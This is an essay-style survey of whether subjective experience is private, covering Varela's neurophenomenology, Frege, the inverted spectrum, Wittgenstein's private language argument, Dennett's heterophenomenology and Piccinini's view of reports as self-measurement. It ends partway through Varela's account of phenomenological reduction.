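# Is subjective experience private or personal? Neurophenomenology and the claim that first-person reports create new distinctions

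## What "private", "personal" and "report" mean in this dispute

In *Neurophenomenology* (1996), the Chilean biologist and philosopher Francisco Varela wrote, "Experience is clearly a personal event, but that does not mean it is private". Experience here means what it is like for someone to perceive, feel or think something, such as how coffee tastes to the person drinking it or how a toothache feels to the person who has it. Varela denied that such experiences are private, though most people would call them that. He also held that putting an experience into words shapes it, while others would say that the words only record it. Philosophers and psychologists still argue about both claims.

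Varela (1946–2001) had written a Harvard thesis on insect eyes, and by 1996 he was directing neuroscience research in Paris for the CNRS, the French national research centre. His paper was a reply to *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), in which the philosopher David Chalmers asked why the brain's processing comes with any experience at all, a question he called the hard problem. Varela agreed that experience does not reduce to anything else, but he doubted that any new theoretical ingredient would close the gap between brain processes and experience. He instead proposed neurophenomenology, a research programme that joins disciplined first-person description to brain science, in which descriptions of experience and findings about the brain should limit and correct each other. Froese and Sykes write in *The pragmatics, embodiment, and efficacy of lived experience* that it continues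 to inspire empirical work.

### Several senses of "private"

Much of the disagreement over Varela's sentence comes from the word "private", which has more than one meaning. A person can think an experience such as a toothache is private in one sense and not at all private in another.

An experience is private in the ownership sense if only one person can have it. If a woman and her brother both have a toothache, equally bad and in the same molar, there are still two toothaches, hers and his. Philosophers have often treated this as a matter of logic and not of biology, and Raleigh, in *Phenomenal Privacy, Similarity and Communicability*, collects statements to that effect from A. J. Ayer, P. F. Strawson and Michael Tye. He also separates two claims within it, that the pain belongs to her and that nobody else could feel that very pain. The second does not obviously follow from the first. If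 surgeons could join the siblings' nervous systems, both might feel one and the same ache, and it might still be hers because it depends on her for its existence. Someone who thinks the pain is private in the full ownership sense must rule out such a case as impossible in principle.

In the knowledge sense, an experience is private if only the person who has it can know it, or know it directly. Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) shaped most later discussion of the subject, considered the claim that "only I can know whether I am really in pain". Schroeder (2024), in *Can I Have Your Pain?*, takes this sense to be Wittgenstein's main concern and explains why people slide into it from the ownership sense. They picture the mind as an enclosed place that nobody else can enter, so nobody else can have the pains inside it and therefore, strictly speaking, nobody else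 can know about them.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny used sneezes to show that something can belong to one person without being secret. Nobody else can have my sneeze, because if you sneeze, the sneeze is yours, but it doesn't follow that you cannot know about mine. Likewise, the brother who sees his sister press her jaw, chew on one side and refuse ice cream can say he knows she has a toothache, while accepting that the toothache is hers alone. Schroeder reasonably cautions that anyone can see sneezes and blushes, but not pains. Kenny's comparison therefore leaves open whether pains are secret for some reason other than ownership.

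The meaning of "directly" in "or know it directly" also matters. If it means "by feeling it", then the sister knows her pain in a way her brother does not, but this nearly repeats that the pain is hers. The more interesting claim concerns what he can know by any means. He seems well able to know that she is in pain. It is harder for him to know whether her pain feels the way his did last winter. Raleigh uses this kind of comparison to define privacy in the knowledge sense: a feature of someone's experience is private if nobody else can know whether, or how, it resembles features of their own.

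Defined this way, the two senses at first seem separable in principle as well as in ordinary talk. Suppose an all-knowing informant tells the brother that the two aches are just alike. The sister's ache would still be hers alone, yet he would know what it was like. Raleigh argues that this case fails. He thinks that if two feelings could never, even in principle, appear side by side in one consciousness, there is no fact about how alike they are, so the informant has nothing to tell. If he is right, anyone who accepts ownership in its full form must also accept privacy of knowledge. The argument does not affect the brother, who granted only that the pain belongs to his sister.

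People also call an experience private when they mean that words cannot capture it. The usual term for this is "ineffable". Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) lists it separately from "private" among the properties that philosophers have traditionally given to qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Dennett himself thinks qualia do not exist, but one of his examples shows why the two properties should be kept separate. A bird guide describes the cry of the osprey as a series of short, sharp whistles that sounds annoyed. Someone who then hears an osprey finds that the description is accurate but falls well short of the sound. Yet the cry is not secret, because anyone who goes to the right lake can hear it.

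The sister with the toothache may find no better word than "throbbing" and feel that it misses most of what she has, while her dentist, who has had the same trouble, knows what she means. Or she may describe the ache fluently while her brother wonders whether "throbbing" picks out the same thing in her as in him. Wittgenstein took that worry to its limit with the idea of a private language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains this as a language whose words refer to what only the speaker can know, so that no one else could understand them. A diary in code does not count, since somebody might crack the code. The step from "only I can know it" to "no one else can understand me" is open to dispute. The philosopher Edward Craig held that two people could understand each other's words for their sensations if the sensations were alike, even if neither could ever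 find that out. Raleigh's argument about likeness is an attempt to refute him.

Varela used "private" in a sense that doesn't quite match any of these. He said that experience is not private "in the sense of some kind of isolated subject" who lands in a ready-made world. That is a picture of what a person is, and someone can reject it without accepting that two people could share a toothache. He called experience "personal", meaning that it belongs to someone who lives it from their own standpoint, but is still open to other people. So he kept ownership in its everyday form. He rejected something closer to the knowledge sense, since he also insisted that the study of experience is no "private trip" and that its results are meant for other people to check.

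### Who describes the experience, and when

Researchers sort methods of studying experience by grammatical person. In a first-person approach, people examine and describe their own experience, as when the sister keeps notes on her toothache. In a third-person approach, an observer draws conclusions about her from evidence that any other observer could gather, such as swelling, grimaces, reaction times or electrical activity in the brain. In a second-person approach, someone such as a dentist or trained interviewer talks with her and uses her answers to choose the next question. *On the Second-Person Method* describes how Varela placed all three positions within one network of social exchange, which allows the second person to mediate the exploration of experience.

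Varela called the usual opposition of first-person and third-person accounts misleading, because the scientists who write objective accounts are people with bodies, working in a community. For him, a method's rigour depended on whether it lets a community check the results, so the labels do not rank the approaches by reliability. A critic can accept this and still suspect that some methods are much easier to check than others.

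First- and second-person work relies heavily on verbal reports, which are what people say or write about their own experience, from one-word answers to long interviews. Chalmers put the ability to report on one's mental states among the "easy" problems of consciousness, because explaining it means explaining a function, namely how a system gets information about its own states and turns it into speech. A scientist could explain that function without learning why a toothache hurts. Reporting an experience is therefore different from having it, even when the two occur together.

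The word "report" also suggests that an event happens first and that describing it afterward leaves it unchanged. Whether this is true of experience is one of the points in dispute, and the difficulty arises before anyone speaks, because people neither attend to nor describe much of what they experience. Someone deep in conversation can drink a whole cup of coffee, tasting it throughout, without thinking about the taste. Phenomenologists, the philosophers who study experience as it appears to the person who has it, call this pre-reflective experience. It differs from unconscious processing because the drinker does experience the taste. Reflection means turning attention to one's own experience, as when the drinker stops talking and notices the taste.

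People know their own pre-reflective experience only by reflecting on it, usually a moment afterwards. They cannot compare an unnoticed taste with a noticed one, because attending to the unnoticed taste means noticing it. "The effect of reporting" can also mean several things, because a person who gives a report has usually paid attention, remembered something and chosen words, often in reply to someone else's question. Any of these might make a difference without the others.

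The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether other people can learn about someone's experience only through what that person says about it. The second is whether describing an experience adds distinctions that it did not have, where a distinction is a difference within an experience that the person can mark and pick out again. The answers are independent, so someone might think that we depend entirely on what people say but that honest descriptions change nothing, or that we can tell a good deal about each other's experience without words but that words still change it. Answering yes to both questions is harder to accept, because other people could then never learn quite what the experience was like before the person described it.

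### One sip of coffee

Suppose a person drinks some coffee and, when a friend asks how it tastes, says "bitter". An interviewer then spends ten minutes asking when the bitterness in that one sip began, whether anything was there before it, and where it was. At the end the drinker says that the bitterness came late, and at the sides of the tongue.

The longer answer is consistent with the short one, and all sides can accept that the drinker can now make distinctions that "bitter" left out. They disagree about what the drinker experienced during the sip and what the questions did. There are four ways to read the case.

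The questions may have uncovered a difference that the drinker had already felt. On this reading, the drinker had felt the bitterness come late and at the sides, but gave a casual answer because the friend had asked casually. These features of the experience were pre-reflective until the interviewer drew the drinker's attention to them, and describing them did not change how the sip had felt.

To say that the questions uncovered something in the experience, this reading has to claim that the drinker already felt it. That is a stronger claim than saying the drinker's nerves responded to it, as an exercise from Dennett shows. When you pluck the low string of a guitar, it may sound like one simple thing. If you touch the string lightly at the octave fret and pluck again, you hear a high, pure harmonic. When you then pluck the open string once more, you can plainly hear the harmonic inside the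 note. Dennett says the complexity was there all along, since the listener relied on it to tell a guitar from a lute. He also says that the listener's experience has changed dramatically. Both can be true, because "there all along" applies to what the ear and brain were responding to. In the same way, the drinker's nerves may have registered a late, sideways bitterness at the first sip without its having felt late or sideways.

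The interviewer may instead have selected part of the experience. The sip included heat, a burnt smell, some roughness and the relief of sitting down. The interviewer asked about time and place, so the drinker attended to those and the rest faded. Everything in the report is then true of the sip, but the report is lopsided. Ten minutes of questions about the smell would have produced an equally true report with hardly a detail in common. Selection, unlike plain uncovering, loses other details, and by the end the drinker may be unable to say whether the coffee was hot.

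The questions may also have made definite what had been indefinite. Feelings may not come with every detail filled in, so the bitterness may have been neither late nor not late before the interviewer asked. Someone who gets home in low spirits may be neither exactly sad nor exactly tired until a friend offers one of those words and it fits. If the sip was like that, the timing of its bitterness was only loosely defined, and the drinker settled it by answering. Some answers would still have been wrong, since "late" suited the sip and "sudden" would have jarred, but no single answer was right beforehand. A different interviewer might have brought the same drinker to a different but equally faithful description.

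Lastly, the questions may have produced a new experience. By the tenth minute the drinker is remembering the sip, perhaps while finding a trace of coffee on the teeth or half imagining the taste again with the interviewer's questions in mind. "Late and at the sides" may describe this newer experience accurately, but it is a mistake if the drinker offers it as a description of the sip.

Production need not be a failure, though. Varela wrote that his method of examining experience does "bring forth new phenomena", though it does not "uncover" an objective ground. He saw no harm in that, because he rejected the idea of a fixed standard for normal experience. Dennett notes that when wine tasters and musicians train, a taste or sound that had seemed single and unanalysable becomes something compound that they can describe, and they then say the experience itself has changed. The interview may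 well make the drinker's next cup taste late and at the sides. That would show that reporting had changed a later experience, but not what the earlier one had been like.

The interviewer's transcript would be the same in all four cases. Asking the drinker to choose between them does not settle much either, since the drinker has only memory to go on. Dennett compares memory to an imaginary cable that carries one person's experience into another person's head. Either link could be wired the wrong way round, and nothing in the resulting experience would reveal it. Different readings may also fit different parts of the longer answer. The drinker may have felt the bitterness come late, but mentioned the sides of the tongue only because the interviewer asked where it was.

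## The view that experience is private, and the reply that nothing private does any work

People who defend privacy usually start from ownership, which nearly everyone grants in some form, and try to derive privacy in the knowledge sense from it. The German logician Gottlob Frege did this in about two pages of *Der Gedanke* (1918), known in English as "The Thought". His main subject was thoughts, such as the one Pythagoras's theorem expresses, but he first had to work out what belongs to a person's inner world. He grouped sense impressions, feelings, moods and wishes under the word *Vorstellungen*, usually translated as "ideas".

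Frege held that ideas, such as sense impressions and pains, have four characteristics. First, nobody can see or touch them. When he walks past a green meadow, he sees the meadow and has an impression of green, but he does not see the impression. Second, people have ideas, as contents of their consciousness. Third, an idea needs a bearer, someone who has it. The meadow is there whether or not he looks at it, but a pain that nobody has makes no sense. Fourth, each idea has only one bearer. If he is in pain, a friend may pity him, but the pity is the friend's and the pain is his.

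Frege supports the last point with the example of a strawberry that his colour-blind companion on the walk cannot pick out among its leaves. He asks whether the companion sees the leaf as red, the berry as green, or both in some colour Frege has never seen, and calls these questions unanswerable and, strictly speaking, nonsensical. To compare two people's impressions, someone would have to have both in a single consciousness. Even if an impression could vanish from the companion's mind and one appear in Frege's at the same moment, nobody could say whether it was the same one, because being in Frege's consciousness is part of what makes an impression his. He wonders whether a divine mind might contain everybody's ideas, doubts that they would then still be ours, and sets the question aside as beyond human knowledge. Raleigh's argument about likeness depends on the same side-by-side comparison.

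Frege can infer that impressions are in some sense unknowable to others from the fact that each belongs to one person, but only if comparing two impressions requires one person to have both. People can compare the heights of two trees in different countries by measuring each with a tape. Frege assumes that no such measure exists for impressions, and what he says about the strawberry depends on that assumption.

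Frege argued that if the Pythagorean theorem were an idea, each person would have their own, and two people disputing it would be like two people arguing over whether "the" hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the one in his own pocket. Since science isn't like that, he concluded that many people can grasp the same thought, and that sentences convey thoughts rather than ideas. In *On Sense and Reference* he had noted that the name "Bucephalus", Alexander the Great's horse, is likely to call up different ideas in a painter, a rider and a zoologist, though they can all talk about the same horse. So for Frege a report can be public because it does not convey the speaker's impressions.

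### The inverted spectrum

Frege's companion misses the strawberry, which reveals that his experience differs. In the seventeenth century, John Locke had imagined a difference that nothing would reveal, in which a violet looks to one person the way a marigold looks to another. Philosophers now call such cases the inverted spectrum, and the argument based on them goes roughly as follows.

1. A brother and sister sort colours identically. They match the same samples, find the same berries, and agree that orange lies between red and yellow.
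2. Suppose that strawberries give the brother the colour experience that grass gives his sister, and grass gives him the one she gets from strawberries, with the shades in between swapped to fit. All the likenesses and differences among his colours survive the swap, so he too finds orange between red and yellow.
3. He learned "red" when adults pointed at strawberries, as she did, so he calls strawberries red.
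4. No question or sorting task would therefore expose the difference.
5. Nothing in the story seems contradictory, and if it is possible, what red is like for a person goes beyond anything that person says or does.
6. So nobody else can know, from what the brother says or does, what red is like for him.

The second step needs colour experience to be symmetrical enough for the swap to leave no trace, and experiments that compare people's colour experience provide evidence about whether it is. The sixth step covers only words and behaviour, so if crossed wiring behind the brother's eyes caused the inversion, a neuroscientist might still find the wiring. The defender of privacy will answer that this shows a difference between two brains, and that somebody still has to know which experience goes with which brain.

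Frege could not have used this argument, although it sounds like his, because in the story the question of how the brother's red compares with his sister's has a hidden answer. Frege thought the question made no sense. "Private" can thus mean either that the fact about whether two people's experiences are alike is hidden or that there is no such fact.

### Why the report comes to look like the only window

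The version of privacy that fits most easily into science comes from Chalmers (2004), in *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, which divides the evidence into two kinds. When a woman listens to music, observers can record the sound, the activity in her auditory cortex, her tapping foot and anything she says. Chalmers calls these third-person data. He counts what the music is like for her as first-person data, which a full science of music would also have to explain. Only she has direct access to this experience, while everybody else has to study it through her behaviour or brain processes. A "consciousness meter" that displayed people's experiences would remove the difficulty, but researchers would need a theory of consciousness to build one. Chalmers thinks research can progress despite this limitation, and he imagines a Robinson Crusoe with the latest brain scanner making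 considerable progress alone on his island.

Researchers mostly learn about experience by asking people. When someone reports an experience, a strict behaviourist would record only that she made certain noises. Chalmers would treat her report as a scientist treats a colleague's account of an observation, and believe it unless there was a specific reason to doubt it. He acknowledges that this requires assuming that other people have experiences and that their reports by and large reflect them, which researchers cannot test directly. He compares this to the physicist's assumption that there is an external world which perception reflects. The comparison is a little generous, because physicists can check each other's observations by looking at the same dial.

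This makes it easy to conclude that other people can learn about a person's experience only from what that person says. The sister alone has direct access to her toothache. Her brother can observe her behaviour, and her dentist might have a brain scan, but a scan indicates pain only after someone has matched scans with pain, and the people who did the matching relied on volunteers to say when it hurt. Wincing seems to have the same problem, because someone has to know already that people who wince are in pain. Everything anyone else knows about her toothache would then depend on what people say. Thomas Nagel, whom *Killing the Observer* quotes, gives a reason to mistrust the scan in particular. He thought that if the facts of experience are accessible from only one point of view, it is a mystery how their true character could show in the workings of an organism.

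This conclusion does not follow from privacy alone. It also requires the premise that behaviour and brain activity have no bearing on experience until we interpret them using someone's verbal reports. Chalmers does not assert this premise. He calls reports by far the most common source of data about experience, but he accepts others. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis showed monkeys a different image in each eye, which makes people see first one image and then the other, and trained the monkeys to signal each switch by pressing a bar. Firing in the primary visual cortex mostly followed the images, while firing in later areas such as the inferior temporal cortex followed the switches. Treating the bar-press as a sign of experience requires assuming that monkeys are conscious and that they consciously see whatever they can use to guide voluntary action. Chalmers finds this reasonable, though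 less secure than trusting human speech, and thinks such assumptions become more questionable the further researchers move from humans.

The inverted spectrum also counts against the view that reports are the only window onto experience, because the brother's words fail to reveal the inversion just as his sorting does. Someone who accepts that argument has reason to think that reports convey the pattern of likenesses among a person's colours and nothing about the colours themselves. Anyone who holds that reports are the only window must therefore treat experience as private enough that winces and scans can't reveal it, but not so private that words can't either. They must also explain why words can reveal what a wince cannot, and the natural explanation is that words describe the experience, while a wince is only a symptom of it.

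### The diary of the sensation "S"

Wittgenstein's discussion of private language, in sections 243 to 315 of *Philosophical Investigations*, criticizes this picture of words describing a thing that only the speaker can inspect. He first contrasts it with how people learn to talk about pain. A child falls and cries, and adults comfort it and teach it exclamations and later sentences. Others can understand and correct the child from the start, because the child uses the words alongside crying. A truly private word would have to name a sensation with no natural expression.

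Wittgenstein imagines someone who wants to keep a diary of a recurring sensation and writes "S" in a calendar on each day it comes. The diarist cannot explain "S" in words, since other people could then understand it. He can only point to the sensation inwardly, by concentrating on it as he writes the sign. This is supposed to connect the sign to the sensation in a way he will remember correctly in future.

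Suppose a man names a sensation "S" on Monday, and on Thursday feels something and wonders whether it is S again. He cannot compare the two sensations, because Monday's is over. He has no settled practice with the sign either, since he first used it on Monday. He has only his impression that the sensations are the same, and that impression is what he wanted to check. Wittgenstein writes that in such a case "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concludes that we cannot talk about "right" here at all.

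An obvious objection is that the diarist can check one memory against another, as someone unsure when a train leaves might picture the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein answers that this helps only because there is a real timetable for the mental picture to match. Without one, the diarist is like a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Wittgenstein also compares private definition to the right hand giving money to the left. The right hand can write a deed of gift and the left a receipt, but none of the usual consequences of a gift will follow.

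Next he imagines a use for the sign. The diarist discovers that whenever he writes "S", a manometer (a pressure gauge) shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can now tell that his blood pressure is rising without the gauge, which is useful. But whether he recognised the sensation correctly no longer matters. If he misidentified it every time and the gauge still showed a rise, nothing would have gone wrong. The sign now has a meaning that someone reading the gauge could learn.

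The best-known passage illustrates the same point with a group of people who each have a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might hold different things, constantly changing things, or nothing. If the word "beetle" still has a use among these people, that use is not to name the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

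Wittgenstein did not think pains unreal or unimportant, though readers often take the beetle to show that he did. He anticipated this reading by having an imagined opponent ask him to admit that pain-behaviour with pain differs from pain-behaviour without it. He replies by asking what difference could be greater. The sensation, he says, is "not a something, but not a nothing either". The beetle drops out as irrelevant only if "pain" works as a label for an object that each person privately inspects, and he wants people to give up that assumption.

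### What the argument shows

Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the diary argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the older debate began with a reading on which the argument is about unreliable memory: the diarist cannot check whether he has called the right sensation "S". Critics replied that memory is just as fallible about trees and trains, so an argument that ruled out private language on this ground would rule out public language too. Kenny took the difficulty to be about meanings rather than facts. On his reading, the diarist has to remember what "S" means, but he need not always apply it correctly.

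The encyclopedia finds that Kenny's reading still depends on doubts about memory, since a person can know something without being infallible about it. On its own reading, the problem arises on Monday, when the diarist first writes the sign, and not on Thursday, when the diarist tries to remember what it meant. Attending to a sensation while writing a letter never gave the sign a use, so the diarist has nothing to remember well or badly. This seems the strongest of the three readings because it does not rely on any special weakness of memory and it fits the timetable passage, where the missing item is the timetable itself.

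Saul Kripke's 1982 book placed the sections within a larger puzzle about rules. The finite number of additions a person has done fits indefinitely many rules, which give different answers for new sums. What makes it true that the person meant addition by "plus", and not one of the others? Kripke's Wittgenstein answers that no fact about the individual does. A community counts someone as meaning addition when that person passes its tests. A private language is then impossible from the outset, because its lone speaker has no such community. The encyclopedia objects that this makes the passages on the diary superfluous, and points out that Wittgenstein himself dismisses the puzzle as a misunderstanding.

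The readings disagree about a Crusoe isolated from birth who invents signs for the things around him. If meaning requires an actual community, his signs are hard to explain, which is awkward because people can easily imagine him. If the problem is only with defining a word by inner pointing alone, he poses no difficulty, because the things around him exist independently of his impressions and he can return to them.

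Some philosophers reject the argument. Brian Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, concludes that the reasoning of section 258 cannot be cogent, and Stephen Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, sets out three interpretations and thinks none succeeds. A natural objection is that the diarist may have a reliable ability to recognise S, so that Thursday's "yes" is correct when the ability works normally and mistaken when he is feverish or half asleep. That would supply the missing difference between being right and seeming right. But an ability that can work or fail is presumably something in the diarist's nervous system that other people could study, in which case "S" is no longer a word that only he could understand.

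Even if the argument fully succeeds, it concerns how words get their meaning, and the sister's toothache is still hers. Wittgenstein compares "sensations are private" with "one plays patience by oneself", which explains what sort of game patience is rather than reporting a discovery about its players. He is more critical of the stronger claim that nobody can have another person's pain. Two chairs can be exactly the same, and if it makes sense to call two people's pains the same, then both people can have the same pain. Conjoined twins might even feel it in the same place. He recalls seeing someone in a discussion strike his chest and insist that nobody else could have *this* pain, and remarks that stressing the word "this" does not establish what would count as the same pain or a different one. He also says that, in the normal sense of "know", other people very often know when someone is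 in pain.

If the argument works, the brother's word "red" does not mean his own inner sample, so an inverted spectrum would not make him and his sister mean different things by it. But the argument does not show that an inversion is impossible, because we can describe one in public words, by saying that strawberries look to one person the way grass looks to another.

### "I am in pain" as an expression

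Wittgenstein's remarks about the crying child bear more directly on the window. He says that the verbal expression of pain replaces crying and does not describe it. When the sister tells her brother that her tooth hurts, she is expressing pain, as she might by pressing a hand to her jaw, and not reporting something she found by inspection. This explains his otherwise perverse remark that nobody can say of himself that he knows he is in pain, except perhaps as a joke. If someone said seriously that he knew what "pain" meant but couldn't tell whether what he had now was pain, we would not know what to make of it.

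If this is right, then at least for pain, we can't contrast words that describe with winces that are only symptoms. The brother is in much the same position whether he hears "it hurts" or sees her flinch, and in neither case is he observing a sign of something behind it. This would remove the only-window thesis's basis for ranking words above everything else.

Wittgenstein's account works well for "ouch" and "it hurts", and it explains how a child learns to talk about sensations. It gives less help with the detailed reports that psychologists collect, where the speaker does seem to be trying to get something right. "I had toothache all last week" does not replace a cry, and it can be false in the way that "it rained all last week" can. The coffee drinker who says that the bitterness came late, and at the sides of the tongue, seems to be describing something if anyone ever does. Wittgenstein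 allows that people describe their states of mind, but warns that this differs from describing a room. He suggests thinking of descriptions as tools for particular purposes, like an engineer's cross-section, rather than as pictures that simply portray the facts. He also says that repeating an expression of sensation is the beginning of the language-game, not its end.

### Reports as data: Dennett's heterophenomenology

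Dennett's procedure for handling those detailed reports is heterophenomenology, the phenomenology "of another not oneself", which he defends most fully in *Who's On First?* (2003). The experimenter records the sounds a person makes, transcribes them, and interprets them as reports, questions, corrections and requests. Button-presses count too, if the two have agreed on what a press means. From all this the experimenter compiles a catalogue of what the person believes about their own experience, called the person's heterophenomenological world. The experimenter works out what is in this world as a reader works out what is true in a novel, without asking whether it really happened. The experimenter then has to explain why things seem that way to the person, drawing on what was happening in their brain and surroundings.

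Within the catalogue, the person has complete authority. If the drinker says the bitterness came late, then it seemed to her to come late. If she says that part of the taste defies description, that goes in too. But she has no authority over why it seemed that way. Dennett admits that this is a slightly creepy departure from how people normally treat each other. If someone runs into his laboratory shouting that the building is on fire, the heterophenomenologist writes down that the subject believes the building is on fire, and asks what it is like to believe that.

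This neutrality is useful in interpreting experiments on masked priming. Experimenters flash a word, immediately cover it with a pattern, and ask people to complete the letters "fri". People shown "cold" tend to write "frigid", and people shown "scared" tend to write "fright", though both groups sincerely say that they saw no word. Either they saw it consciously and the mask erased the memory, or they never saw it consciously but it still influenced their answers. The volunteers cannot tell which by introspection. Dennett would record that no word seemed to be there, and leave the choice open until a theory supported by other evidence favours one explanation. People might then learn from the theory whether they had been conscious of the word.

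*Quining Qualia* uses the same idea more aggressively. In its example, two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, have worked for years at Maxwell House, keeping the coffee's flavour constant. Both used to love the coffee, but neither does now. Chase says that it tastes the same to him as ever but his standards have risen. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but his sense of taste has changed, so he no longer gets that flavour. If each man had private and direct knowledge of his qualia, he should know which change had taken place. But Chase can only compare today's taste with his memory of the old one, and if both had drifted together, he would still say what he says now. Tests of his taste buds, or of how well he discriminates flavours, might favour one explanation over the other, but then he would be learning about his own qualia from other people.

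Dennett then applies the inverted spectrum to a single person. Someone wakes after secret surgery to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow. The surgeon could have crossed the channels that run from the eyes, or left those alone and crossed the links through which the patient remembers how grass used to look. The patient would say the same thing either way. So if qualia can be swapped undetectably between two people, they can also be swapped within one person without that person knowing, and what was supposed to be private to its owner is hidden from the owner too. This is part of his case for rejecting qualia, though he does not deny that people have conscious experiences or that those experiences have properties.

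A defender can reply that Chase knows what this sip of coffee is like, whatever last year's was like. That seems right, and Dennett's cases do not count against it. But Chase does not know much if he does not know whether this taste matches any other, past or present. He is then close to the position of the man with the diary, who can point to what he has now and say "this".

### The objection that experience has gone missing

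In 1994 Joseph Levine made the standard complaint that the primary data for a theory are conscious experiences themselves, while Dennett's catalogue contains only people's judgements about them. Dennett replies by laying out a series that runs from the experiences to the beliefs about them, then to the verbal judgements that express the beliefs, and finally to the sounds the person makes. Investigators start from the sounds and work back as far as the beliefs, and Levine wants them to go one step further, to the experiences. Dennett says that if a person has experiences she does not believe she has, they are as inaccessible to her as to anyone else, so including them would add no usable data. If she believes in experiences she does not have, investigators need to explain the belief.

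Dennett treats the first case too quickly. On the phenomenologists' account, the drinker who tasted her coffee all through a conversation without noticing the taste had a pre-reflective experience about which she believed nothing at the time. A question a minute later may still bring it to mind. Dennett can add this later belief to the catalogue, beside the earlier lack of one, and stay neutral about whether the taste had been there all along. But the catalogue then records only a change in what she believes. Anyone who studies pre-reflective experience also wants to know whether there was a change in what she could find out.

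The dispute goes deeper in the second case. Even if a scientist fully explained, in terms of neurons, why the sister believes that her tooth hurts, Chalmers would still ask why it hurts. Dennett challenged his critics to describe an experiment that their approach permits and his forbids, and Chalmers conceded that there is none. Whenever Chalmers describes a report as a guide to first-person data, Dennett can describe it as third-person data. Chalmers thinks the two sides differ in how they interpret the results. He prefers what the psychologist Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology, which accepts a report as a guide to experience unless there is a specific reason to distrust it. In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, Velmans links Dennett's neutrality to his denial that qualities such as redness and itchiness really exist. Dennett says that the method leaves that question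 open and that his own austere theory needs the support of evidence like any other.

If no experiment can decide between the two camps, as conceded, then neither uses private data, meaning evidence that only one person has, in the laboratory. The camps could still be using the same experiments to explain different things, just as a theory of tides and a theory of what sailors believe about tides could draw on the same logbooks.

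Dennett rules out what he calls lone-wolf autophenomenology, where the researcher is the only subject and takes his own word as established fact. He says scientists may try their experiments on themselves, but the insight counts only once they have confirmed it with controlled tests on other people. He had much the same suspicion of phenomenology, and Varela had an answer to it.

### Piccinini: the person as a measuring instrument

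Traditional accounts of science require evidence to be public, meaning that different investigators can use the same method and reach agreement. Alvin Goldman pointed out in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* that this seems to exclude introspection, although cognitive scientists rely on their subjects' introspection all the time. Some respond that science should do without first-person data, and others that it must make an exception for private evidence. In *First Person Data, Publicity and Self-Measurement*, Gualtiero Piccinini (2009) thinks that both sides wrongly assume first-person data are private.

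He proposes that a person who gives a report acts as an instrument that measures itself. The driver of a car does not need to see into the fuel tank, because everyone in the car can read the gauge, and a mechanic can test the gauge by filling the tank with a known amount. In an experiment, the instructions set up the instrument, the person processes the stimulus, and the report is the reading. These reports are the data, and they are public because anyone can hear them. Other laboratories can repeat the procedure, and researchers can look for the conditions under which people give good or poor readings.

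The difference from Dennett is in what investigators may conclude. *How to Improve on Heterophenomenology* (2010) proposes six amendments to Dennett's method, including using other sources of first-person data besides reports and giving up agnosticism about whether reports are true. In *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, Piccinini adds that what researchers extract about someone's mental states from a report should depend on all their evidence from speech, behaviour and the brain.

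Dennett cites experiments on mental rotation in which Roger Shepard and his students showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether the two showed the same object from different angles. Most people said that they turned one figure round in their imagination. The time they took rose almost linearly with the angle between the drawings, at about 60 degrees a second for practised subjects. Dennett takes the experiment as proof that psychologists suspend belief in reports, since otherwise nobody would have needed it. On Piccinini's approach, it looks like a check on reports as an instrument, and the result gives more reason to trust what people say about turning images in their heads. The check was not final, because Zenon Pylyshyn and others soon offered different explanations of the timing, much as investigators argue about the readings of physical instruments.

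In *Scientific Methods Must Be Public*, Piccinini also considers a harder case, descriptive experience sampling, a method developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt. People carry a beeper through the day and note whatever was in their experience at the moment it sounded. No experimenter is present, and nobody controls what they are doing. Piccinini calls this as good a candidate as any for a method that relies on private data, but he argues that it is still public.

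A person who believes experience is private can accept nearly all of this, because reports can be public while the experience they describe is not, just as a fuel gauge is visible while the tank is closed. Chalmers already treats reports as public access to something that only the subject observes directly. Piccinini does not claim to have shown that experience itself is public, since the first of his six amendments is to set consciousness aside. Reports also differ from a fuel gauge in two ways. A mechanic can check the gauge by putting a dipstick into the tank, but researchers can only compare the sister's reports of toothache with one another, with her behaviour and with her nerves. And looking at the gauge doesn't change the amount of petrol, whereas Chalmers warns that people can report the finer structure of an experience only by attending to it, "which may well change the character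 of the experience".

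## Varela's view: experience is personal but open to others

Varela says that experience is personal but not private. He means more than that experience has public signs, which many defenders of privacy would accept. Alongside this remark he makes three claims without clearly separating them. The first is that people who examine their own experience do so for others, who check the results. The second is that objective science is also the work of people in a community, so rigour is not limited to third-person methods. The third is that no subject is isolated, because each person's consciousness is bound up with other people's.

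Someone who thinks experience is private can consistently accept what Varela says about checking and about scientists. Only his claim about isolation contradicts the view that nobody else can know what a person feels, and even that claim does not imply that one person can have another's toothache.

### From attention to description

Varela based his confidence that other people can check a description of experience on a method from phenomenology, the tradition Edmund Husserl founded in Germany in the early twentieth century. Its central technique is the phenomenological reduction, in which a person trains to suspend habitual beliefs about an experience and examine how it appears. Varela warned that this sense of "reduction" runs counter to the sense of reducing the mind to the brain. He described four "moments" of the technique that overlap in practice: reduction, intuition, description and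 training.

Suppose the sister wants to examine her toothache. She takes some things for granted about it, perhaps that it never lets up and that last month's filling is to blame. In what Varela calls reduction, she sets these beliefs aside without deciding whether they are true. She lets her thoughts go by and attends to how they arise, without trying to stop thinking, which Varela says is impossible. He suggests that his readers try this at once, since they are probably commenting silently on what reduction is and what it reminds them of.

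If this works, the experience becomes more vivid and less cluttered, and she can vary it in imagination, asking whether it would still be this ache if it stopped throbbing or if she no longer minded it. Mathematicians vary a figure in the same way to see which properties stay the same. At some point she may have what Varela calls an "Aha!" experience and feel sure that she has noticed something essential. This is the moment of intuition. To the suspicion that it is vague or mystical, Varela replies that a mathematical proof also has to convince somebody in the end.

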